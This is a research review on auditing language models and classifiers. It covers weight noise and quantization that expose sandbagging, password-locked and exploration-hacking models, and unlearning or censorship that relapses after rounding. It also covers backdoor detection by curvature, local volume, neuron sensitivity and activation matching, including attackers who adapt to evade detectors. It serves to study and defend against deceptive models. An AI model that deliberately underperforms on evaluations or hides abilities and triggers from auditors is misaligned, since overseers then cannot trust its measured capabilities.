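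*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of text for deciding which weights to prune. Pruning with less predictable text tended to preserve general abilities, while pruning with more predictable text tended to preserve mathematics and coding. The paper presents this pattern as exploratory. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues got nearly identical layer scores from two collections of general text, which is compatible with the pattern because a layer's score averages over so many directions that a few rare ones would hardly affect it.

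A larger sample of general text would not solve the problem, because averaging would hide the rare behaviour even if the sample included it. A curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 would add only 0.01 to the average. Recording each direction's highest curvature on any single text would make the behaviour stand out, but only if at least one text triggered it.

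## Perturbing all the weights to reveal suppressed behaviour

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Unlike a rare behaviour, which a sample of general text can miss, it happens on the questions that auditors ask, but the low score hides the model's ability. Several researchers have tried to expose that ability by slightly damaging the whole model. They reason that a model builds up its abilities over a long period of training, while an instruction or a little extra training is enough to suppress them. If the suppression breaks before the ability does, the damaged model will score higher than the intact one.

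### Why noise could improve a model

The second-order estimate shows how random damage might help. If noise moves each weight up or down by σ at random, the slopes and interactions average out, as they do with rounding errors, and the average change in loss is about

½·σ²·(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

where each h is one weight's curvature. If a model answers as well as it can, its weights should be close to a minimum of the loss on the right answers. The curvatures there are mostly positive, so noise makes the model worse. A sandbagging model is far from such a minimum, because something is steering it away from the right answers. The curvatures can then add up to a negative number, and noise lowers the average loss. Even if they don't, the slopes are no longer zero, so one of several random draws may happen to move the weights in a helpful direction.

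Nothing in the formula guarantees an improvement, since noise can destroy the ability as easily as the suppression.

### The first results

In 2024, Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of several language models and retested them on multiple-choice questions. They used five random seeds and noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 0.01. Noise at σ = 0.01 causes the same average squared error in the weights as rounding them with a step size of about 0.035.

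They tested three kinds of sandbagging. In the simplest, a prompt told the model to do badly. The second was password-locking, which means training a model to underperform unless a password appears in its input. In the third, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, underperformed without being told to.

They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios they found, along with the result for Mistral Large. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and AI2 consists of school science questions.

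| Model and test | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio when not sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, WMDP | 1.178 | 1.074 |
| Mistral Large | 1.515 | 1.075 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | 10.286 | 1.028 |

A classifier based on the models' responses to noise distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones with 96.2% accuracy. Fabien Roger notes in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* that password-locked models recovered only part of their ability.

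### Scores below chance

The largest ratios are the hardest to interpret, because a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly scores worse than a model that guesses. Noise that simply makes its answers random will then raise its score. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, three imaginary models would fare as follows:

| Model | Score without noise | Score with random answers | Ratio |
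|---|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly on purpose | 5% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Imitates a weaker model | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Answers as well as it can | 80% | 25% | 0.3 |

The first model's ratio is 5 even though noise has destroyed its knowledge. We can detect this model without noise, because a model can avoid the right answers so consistently only if it can identify most of them. On 100 questions, the chance of getting five or fewer right by guessing is less than one in a million.

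Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 means that it got at most 9.7% of the questions right before noise was added, since no score can exceed 100%. Nearly all the AI2 questions have four options, so random answers alone would have given a ratio of at least 2.6. They could account for the whole ratio if the original score was 2.4%. If the original score was higher, the noisy model did better than chance, so some of its ability must have returned.

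The same arithmetic applies to Llama-8B on WMDP, which also has four options per question. Its ratio was 1.178, so its noisy score beat chance only if its original score was above 21.2%. Mistral Large is the clearest positive result of the three, because noise restored its full performance, which guessing could not have done.

Whether a model falls below chance depends on the wording of the instruction. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested three small models on questions from four subjects, with ten options each, so guessing gets 10%. When the prompt told them to sandbag, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as they did without it on 62% to 88% of questions. When the prompt told them to pick the least likely answer, two of the three fell below chance, with accuracy as low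 as 2.4%. Random answers would be about four times as accurate as that.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to sandbag, and Cacioli (2026) investigated how in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. The model's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still twice chance level. It chose option E about half the time, even when Cacioli reordered the options, rather than avoiding the right answer. It got 72% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

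Noise would be a fairer test on this model. Random answers would reduce its score to 10%, so any increase would have to come from recovered ability. A full recovery would give a ratio of 1.75. But Cacioli had already rounded the models to about 5 bits per weight, so this sandbagging had survived one kind of damage. Cacioli also notes that the rounding may have strengthened the preference for certain positions.

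### Picking the best of many runs

The improvement ratio has another bias, because it compares the best of many noisy scores with a score obtained without noise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, with or without noise. On a test of 100 questions, its scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 25 runs, such as five seeds at each of five noise levels, will average about 60%. The ratio is then about 1.2, even though noise has made no difference.

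A longer test reduces the problem. With 1,000 questions, the best run averages about 53%, a ratio of 1.06. Luck inflates the ratio most for models that score badly, which are the ones auditors suspect of sandbagging. If a model has a 10% chance on each of 100 questions, the best of 25 runs averages about 16%, a ratio of 1.6.

Real runs vary less than this, because a model with very little noise will repeat most of its answers. Luck could still explain why the models that weren't sandbagging also had ratios slightly above 1. Auditors could remove the bias by choosing the noise level and seed on half of the questions and measuring the score on the other half, much as Huang did when selecting attention heads to remove.

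### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a much harder test. The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify which. The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The red team trained them to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes.

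Cedar underperformed on most tests unless its input began with a particular string of unused tokens. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its trigger was the layout of its tool descriptions, and changing the indentation from four spaces to two restored its ability. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after getting permission to train them.

The researchers tried noise only after the game was over, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They used low-rank noise, which changes each weight matrix along a few random directions instead of changing every weight independently. They first checked that it worked on models prompted to underperform, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

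On Cedar and Oak, the effect was much smaller. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.018), but the standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen task from the other group only about 66% of the time.

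The below-chance objection doesn't apply to most of these results. Cedar scored 37% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing gets 25%, and guessing doesn't help on programming or hacking tasks. The ratio's drop from about 2 to 1.094 is therefore what we would expect if below-chance scores had inflated the results for prompted models. But it could also mean that suppression tolerates more noise when it comes from training than when it comes from a prompt.

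Comparing the models' scores with and without their passwords shows how large the ratio would have been if noise had removed the suppression completely:

| Model and test | Locked | Unlocked | Ratio for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
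| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |

Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, enough for a full recovery. But these were the best of many runs, and noise often raised the unlocked model's score nearly as much.

To find out what the improvement ratio depended on, Taylor and colleagues measured how far each model's score on each task had fallen below that of the original Llama model. This drop had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratio, and the trend was similar for locked and unlocked models. Noise also helped Oak on reasoning and science questions, where the red team had not meant it to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise detects underperformance whatever its cause. Some of the correlation between the drop and the ratio is built in, because both are calculated using the score without noise. If that score is low by chance, both increase.

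Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test recovered far more of its hidden ability than noise did, restoring its full performance on that test. Cedar's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 37% to 54%, above its unlocked score of 45%. The same training also raised an honest model's score by 10 points, so a large improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. For an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do, this training is better than noise. It also avoids the many repeated runs that noise requires, which take a lot of compute on long tasks.

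### Other tests of noise

A more recent result supports using noise. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studied models that deliberately avoid good answers during reinforcement learning, so that the training has no successes to reward. Adding noise to the weights revealed this underperformance on BigCodeBench, a programming test. The paper calls the result encouraging but expected, because the researchers had created the behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which noise can easily disrupt. The models also reasoned openly about underperforming, so auditors had simpler ways to catch them.

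Other researchers have added noise to a model's internal activity instead of its weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used three models that had learned to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. The researchers used the layer and amount of noise that worked best for each model. Auditors who saw the resulting answers were not significantly better at working out the secrets.

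Roger used noise to help train a password-locked model to solve problems. In each round, the model generated 640 answers and Roger kept 64 of them for training. The model could have learned from any good answers the noise unlocked, but Roger found the approach "surprisingly ineffective". Roger suspects a better algorithm could do much more.

These tests don't contradict each other, because they perturb different things and define success differently. But the clear successes mostly involve suppression that comes from a prompt or narrow training. We know much less about models that learn to sandbag during their main training, where the suppression might be as robust as the ability itself.

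### A censored model, uncensored and rounded

Rounding also changes nearly every weight slightly, although developers don't do it to expose suppressed behaviour. It is therefore a natural experiment, in which changes in the model's behaviour can show which behaviours are fragile.

The best-known case began with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that refuses to discuss many political topics. The American company Perplexity retrained it to answer and named the result R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the training covered about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts. In the description published with *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing the model on more than 1,000 examples to make sure it remained uncensored.

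In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the model with 70 billion weights. Their automated search writes the start of the model's answer, using words that lead into a list of forbidden topics. It then checks whether the model refuses each topic and uses the refused ones to find more. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when its weights were rounded to 8 bits, but none of them at 16 bits.

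When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals in Perplexity's online service, and an engineer there confirmed that the service was running a rounded version of the model. Perplexity had tested the unrounded model during development. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

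This is a large change for such mild rounding, which left almost all the features intact in Duan's tests on other models.

### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Rounding can also undo unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearned models tended to recover that knowledge when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. At 8 bits, they behaved much like the unrounded models.

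The recovery is striking because rounding normally damages memory. The same researchers rounded a model that still knew a collection of news articles. At 4 bits, its score for repeating the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 34.2, and its score for answering questions about them from 63.9 to 54.4. Rounding can't add knowledge, so if an unlearned model recalls more at 4 bits, unlearning must have left the knowledge in the weights but made it inaccessible.

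This is better evidence that suppression is fragile than a higher test score after adding noise would be. Random answers can raise the score on a multiple-choice test, but they can't reproduce the facts in a particular set of articles.

### Rounding away a small change

Training that changes a behaviour often moves the weights only slightly. Suppose we round weights to the nearest 0.01, and fine-tuning had moved one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0338. Both values round to 0.03, so rounding removes the effect of fine-tuning on this weight.

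The effect of rounding therefore depends heavily on the number of bits. Over the same range, an 8-bit grid has steps 17 times smaller than a 4-bit grid. If the 4-bit step is 0.01, the 8-bit step is about 0.0006, so the change of 0.0026 covers more than four 8-bit steps. The fine-tuning would then survive rounding to 8 bits but could disappear at 4 bits, as it did in the experiments on unlearning.

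A commenter on *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* proposed this mechanism to explain the model's return to censorship. Sam Marks, who started the discussion, made the slightly different guess that the model had learned a brittle way of not refusing, which small numerical errors were enough to break. Neither had measured how far the weights moved during training.

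The step-size explanation is incomplete because some weights cross a rounding boundary, so the combined effect of many small changes can survive rounding even when most of the individual changes disappear. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, a change of 0.0026 moves about 26% of them to the next value, so each of those weights changes by 0.01. Suppose fine-tuning raises 100 weights by 0.0026 each and their contributions add up, for a total rise of 0.26. After rounding, about 26 of the weights rise by 0.01 and the rest don't move, so the total rise is still about 0.26, give or take 0.04.

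The combined effect survives rounding much less reliably when it depends on only a few weights. With four weights instead of 100, there is a 30% chance that none of them crosses a rounding boundary and the change disappears. Rounding can also spoil a change that depends on several weights moving in exact proportion, as in the earlier example of two large weights that nearly cancel. Such a change would be closer to the brittle mechanism Marks had in mind.

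R1 1776 also relapsed at 8 bits, where the steps are small. An 8-bit grid has a step of 0.01 only if the weights sharing it span a range of 2.55, though a single unusually large weight could stretch it that far. Another suggestion in the discussion was that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so rounding might have moved the weights back towards their original values. This doesn't fit the 70-billion-weight version well, because that version derives from Llama.

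Adding random noise to the 16-bit model, with the same average squared error as the rounding, would help to decide between these explanations. If the refusals returned, almost any small error would be enough to break the new behaviour. If they didn't, the relapse would have to come from something specific to rounding, such as the weights returning to their old grid values.

### Which behaviour is fragile

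In R1 1776, refusal was more robust than openness, so these cases don't support the idea that suppression is always more fragile than the behaviour it suppresses.

| Model | Learned earlier | Learned later | After noise or rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | Ability | Underperformance | Some ability returns |
| Unlearned model | Knowledge | Not using the knowledge | Knowledge returns at 4 bits |
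| R1 1776 | Refusing political topics | Answering | Refusals return at 8 bits |

In each case, noise disrupted the effects of the more recent training, perhaps because that training changed the weights less or covered a narrower range of examples. A sandbagging prompt doesn't change the weights at all, so its fragility needs a different explanation. Noise might stop the model from following unusual instructions in general, so that it goes back to answering questions normally.

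If perturbing a model changes its behaviour, an auditor therefore can't assume that its developers were hiding the new behaviour. The change might equally show that a safety measure was fragile. Researchers have also built models that misbehave only after rounding. These models, like the relapse of R1 1776, are a reason to audit the exact version that people will use.

### From a fragile behaviour to a component

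None of these experiments shows which part of a network produces the fragile behaviour, because each one perturbs many weights at once and gives a single outcome. If the curvatures add up to −100, for example, the sum could come from one weight with a curvature of −100 or from a million weights with a curvature of −0.0001 each.

Perturbing one part at a time would narrow the search. For R1 1776, someone could start from the 8-bit model, restore one weight matrix at a time to 16 bits, and check whether the refusals stop. Li and colleagues did something similar when they restored single layers of a rounded model and measured the loss. But if the behaviour depended on errors in several matrices, restoring only one might have no effect.

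Ji and colleagues found that a component's sensitivity depends largely on the rest of the network, so even a positive result would need careful interpretation. If restoring one matrix stopped the refusals, this would show that precision in that matrix was enough to protect the new behaviour. The matrix might determine whether the model answers, or it might only pass on a weak signal from an earlier layer that determines this.

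## Detecting backdoors from curvature, volume and sensitivity

Noise can expose sandbagging because auditors already ask the questions on which the model underperforms. With a backdoor, they don't know the trigger, so the model may behave normally however much they perturb it. Researchers describe a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which it works, and by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A well-made backdoor has a high success rate and barely changes clean accuracy, so an auditor without the trigger has to look for evidence inside the model.

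A backdoor might leave a trace in a model's curvature, volume or sensitivity. The model has to store the trigger and the response on top of everything else it has learned, which takes extra information and might shrink the range of weight settings that produce the same behaviour. The backdoor might also change the curvature of the loss, or rely on a few neurons that react strongly to small changes. But weights that serve only the trigger look tolerant of precision loss on ordinary inputs, so a trace should show up only if the backdoor shares weights with the model's normal behaviour.

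### Estimating local volume

Scherlis and Belrose measure the region of weight space around a trained network in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They move from the trained weights in a random direction until the average KL divergence from the original predictions reaches 0.01. The distance travelled is the region's radius in that direction. For a network with n weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average, over all directions, of the radius raised to the power n.

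This estimate is right on average, but almost any sample of directions gives a figure that is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half of the axes and 100 along the rest. It has the same volume as a sphere whose radius is the geometric mean, 10. But a random direction changes all the weights at once and leaves the region when the least tolerant ones reach their limits, so the radius in nearly every direction is about 1.41. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 7 to the power of a million, or 850,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions that run almost entirely along the longer axes, and these are so rare that no realistic sample would include one.

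Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall by stretching the random directions towards weights that seem tolerant, then correcting for the stretching. They find those weights from running averages of the squared slopes, which a common training algorithm called Adam already records. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so they can treat the larger of two estimates as the better one. Oddly, in a small digit-reading network, using the curvatures of single weights reduced the shortfall much more than using the full Fisher matrix, which hardly helped.

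Changing the weights in some directions has no effect on the predictions, so the region's ordinary volume is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure its volume using the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. The local volume is then the probability that a randomly initialised network would behave almost exactly like the trained one, and its negative logarithm is a description length. For Pythia-31M, they estimate a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight at full precision takes only 32 bits, so this is not the shortest description of the model. This may be because the estimated volume is still too small, or because the trained weights lie far from typical starting values.

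### A network trained to fail

To test whether hidden complexity shrinks the volume, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained a "poisoned" version, adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both networks did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images.

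The poisoned network had a smaller local volume even when measured on 1,024 test images that did not come from the poison set. Its volume was also smaller on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This is the best evidence so far that volume can reveal excess complexity without the inputs that caused it.

For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller one only at about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term had slowed its learning until then, and a network that has learned less occupies a larger region. An auditor with only one of the two networks would not know what volume to expect.

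The poisoned network also had no trigger. Learning to fail on the poison set made it perform worse on new images, so the weights responsible must have affected ordinary images too. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged might overlap much less with normal behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose say only that they hope volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming, in which a model conceals its aims.

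### Sharper or flatter

The evidence on curvature is contradictory. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) found that the loss of backdoored image classifiers curved more sharply than that of clean ones. It conjectures that this happens because a backdoored model has to fit two different kinds of data. It measured curvature only on clean training images, so the extra curvature must have come from weights that the models also use for clean images.

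*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same connection to remove backdoors. The method retrains a suspect model towards a smoother loss and uses Fisher information to preserve the model's performance on clean data. The paper tests it against 14 attacks, on tasks ranging from image recognition to text generation. The method's success doesn't show that sharpness can be used to detect backdoors, because retraining can overwrite a backdoor whether or not the original model was unusually sharp.

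*CLIBE* (2024) reports the opposite pattern in text classifiers, where the backdoored models had the flatter loss. It measured curvature after deliberately perturbing the weights, so both findings can be true. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adds that curvature depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, hypothesises that poisoned data lower a model's Fisher trace. Someone who doesn't know how a backdoor got into a model therefore can't know whether to look for unusually high or low curvature.

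### The TrojAI programme

The largest tests of backdoor detection come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In each round, the organisers trained a large set of models, some with backdoors. They released some models with labels and scored detectors on others they kept secret.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes several detectors that examine only the weights. The features a detector can use include the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which Reese and colleagues expect to help most in deep networks, where a backdoor's effects spread across many layers. The scores below come from two simpler methods. One trains a classifier on statistics of each weight matrix, such as its mean, norms and singular values. The other trains a linear classifier on the weights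 themselves. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | AUC, weight statistics | AUC, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – |

Backdoors clearly leave traces in the weights of many models. But even where the ranking was fairly good, the stated probabilities could be badly wrong. In the third malware round, weight statistics had a cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong probabilities, of 0.97. A detector that assigned 50% to every model would have had a lower, and so better, score of 0.69.

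The traces are also hard to interpret. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight norms of clean and backdoored models in one TrojAI round overlapped too much to tell the two apart. They had expected backdoored models to have larger weights, because such a model has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the norm of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time, but they had no good explanation for why it worked.

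Neuron order caused a further difficulty. Two networks trained from different random starting points can contain similar neurons in different positions, so comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. Reese and colleagues report that sorting each matrix's weights by value raised the AUC on a set of digit-reading networks from 0.54 to 0.87. A detector that compared maps of precision needs position by position between models would face the same difficulty.

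Detection also got worse as models grew, at least when the dataset and trigger were held fixed. A large network has many weights that its task barely needs, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes that look like ordinary variation. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also give the classifier more features to fit, so it needs more training examples. In the later rounds, which had larger models, the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, a search for an input that sets off the backdoor.

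### Sensitive neurons

A different approach is to look for neurons that small changes can switch on. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) found that backdoored image classifiers made more errors than clean ones when their neurons were perturbed by the same amount. The most sensitive neurons tended to belong to the backdoor, and pruning them removed it.

The perturbations are chosen to do as much harm as possible to the network's performance on clean images. *BAN* (2024), which later used the idea for detection, multiplies each neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by numbers close to 1. Suppose a rectifier neuron gets a weighted input of 4.8 from an ordinary image and has a bias of −5. The total is −0.2, so the neuron stays off. Raising its weights by 5% and shrinking its bias by 5% gives 5.04 − 4.75, or 0.29, and the neuron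 turns on. If the neuron pushes the network strongly towards the attacker's chosen class, the network will now assign ordinary images to that class.

Before the change, this neuron's weights had no curvature on ordinary images, because a neuron that is off doesn't respond to tiny changes. A bit-allocation method based on curvature would treat it as completely tolerant, but a 5% error in the wrong direction can set off the backdoor. A search for the worst small change can therefore find neurons that the second-order estimate misses.

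Later tests of neuron pruning gave mixed results. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared it with other defences on classifiers whose training data were 5% poisoned. Their rating rises as the attack success rate drops and falls with any loss of clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. Neuron pruning averaged 0.931 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and more varied pictures.

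### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues propose a method that tests single inputs instead of whole models. It uses the same kind of random walk as LLC estimation. At each step, the method records the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the suspect input, treating the model's original answer to that input as correct. If the model handles the input with the same weights as the trusted examples, the two losses should rise and fall together.

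| Step of the walk | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In this made-up example, the trusted example's loss has a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary input's loss and 0 with the triggered input's. The method flags inputs whose average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

Keenan and colleagues use curvature to explain why this should work. A backdoor that used the sharp directions of the clean loss would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably catch it. A stealthy backdoor therefore has to rely mostly on flat directions, as rare behaviours seem to. The random walk moves furthest along those directions, so it disturbs the backdoor independently of the trusted examples. In practice the separation is incomplete, because triggered inputs also use some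 sharp directions.

They tested the method on language models that gave a hostile reply when the input contained a trigger. The table shows the method's AUC for telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, along with the AUC of the best of four methods that examine the model's internal activity.

| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.972 |
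| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag in the prompt | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to disguise its internal activity | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These scores are excellent, even when the trigger is a fact that the model has to infer from a short biography. Of the methods here, this one makes the best use of tolerance to weight changes. It relies on which other inputs share a behaviour's sensitivity, not on how much precision any component needs.

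The method can flag a triggered input only after someone has entered it, so it can't certify a model in advance unless the auditor happens to try the trigger. It also needs examples that the model is known to process normally, and it takes far more computation than reading the model's internal activity once.

On image classifiers, the method's advantage shrank when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.63 on the defence rating, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Part of the decline may come from weaker backdoors, since a backdoor that rarely works leaves a defence little to prevent. The ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues picked the cutoff that gave the best result, which a real defender wouldn't know.

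### Backdoors that survive rounding

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) found no sign that rounding a network's weights breaks backdoors before it breaks normal behaviour. Rounding should break backdoors first if they depend on finely tuned weights. Pandey and Ye trained image classifiers on 10% poisoned data to assign any picture with a small white square in the corner to one particular class, then rounded the weights.

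| Dataset | Bits | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 52.7% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | 32 | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 95.6% | 99.3% |

At 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 38 points of accuracy, but its backdoor's success rate fell by only 9 points, to 91%. The rounded classifier may have put some images in the attacker's class by accident, but even if every misclassified image had gone there, this would explain only a little over half of the 91%. The backdoor was more tolerant of rounding than the classifier's ordinary abilities, perhaps because its trigger, a white square, is a simple, strong signal that appeared in thousands of training images.

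Pandey and Ye also ran five backdoor defences on each model. None detected the backdoor at 8 bits, but four of the five had already failed at full precision. The exception was Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the attacker's class needed a change of size 216, compared with a median of 282. At 8 bits, the method returned the same size, 27.9, for every class.

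Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding flattened the slopes that guide the search. The identical results for all ten classes do suggest that the search failed, rather than that rounding hid the trace. By default, the PyTorch function they used for 8-bit rounding doesn't round convolutional layers, which make up nearly all of this network. If they kept the default, most of the weights were never rounded, which would explain why accuracy didn't change. Neural Cleanse worked again on the traffic-sign model at 4 bits, where they rounded every layer and calculated the slopes in the normal way.

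Besides that 8-bit test, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also provides evidence that backdoors survive rounding. Its control, an ordinary backdoored classifier, had an attack success rate of 94.9% at full precision. The rate stayed above 90% at 8 bits and was still high at 4 bits, while clean accuracy fell from about 83% to 76%.

These backdoors behaved quite differently from the retrained DeepSeek model, which started censoring again at 8 bits. A planted behaviour can be fragile or robust, depending on how it was trained. Some backdoors appear only after rounding, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) suggests catching those by comparing the full-precision and rounded copies of a model. It leaves designing and testing such a detector to future work.

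### Bit allocation as a detector

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a map of bit-widths can reveal a backdoor. The closest work is *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026), which uses a Fisher-based score to divide bits between layers. It does this to make private training data harder to reconstruct from a model, not to find backdoors.

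A basic test on small networks would take little compute. Researchers could train many pairs of clean and backdoored classifiers, allocate bits in each using clean images, and check whether the bit maps within a pair differ more than those of two clean networks. If the flat-direction account is right, the maps should look much the same, because the backdoor's weights would get few bits or none.

That account also implies that if an allocation based on clean images gives the backdoor's weights too few bits, the attack success rate should fall sooner than it does when every weight gets the same number. Pandey and Ye used equal bit-widths, so their results don't settle this.

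### Reference models and false alarms

Nearly all these detectors need something clean for comparison. The TrojAI classifiers learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, usually with the same architecture. *BackFlush* (2026) starts to train a new backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean one, and takes a lower initial loss in the suspect as a sign of an existing backdoor. A detector based on volume or curvature would need a closely matched clean model, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change how well a model tolerates rounding.

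In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) need only a public model that they assume is clean, which can be from a different family than the suspect. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models differ.

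One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The gap between the models was 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the trigger, and about 4 above it on prompts that nearly matched. An auditor might therefore discover the topic without guessing the exact trigger. This comparison works because the trigger is missing, although a missing trigger is a weakness for a precision map.

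Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Huster and colleagues note that half of the labelled models in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, 95% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to less than 2% if only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor.

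Some alarms will also come from real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce "natural Trojans", such as a classifier that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An auditor who found a trace of one of these shortcuts would know that something is wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with the model.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows which test an auditor will use can try to train a model that passes it. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this by rewarding a backdoored model for keeping its internal activity close to the public model's. The attack couldn't hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues caught a disguised model, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because the model was trained to evade detectors of internal activity, not their method. Raw curvature would probably be the easiest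 measure to fool because of the rescaling problem.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for some networks, an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody could find efficiently, even with full access to the weights, without solving mathematical problems believed to be extremely hard. Curvature, local volume and bit-widths are calculated from the weights, so no practical detector based on them could find these backdoors either.

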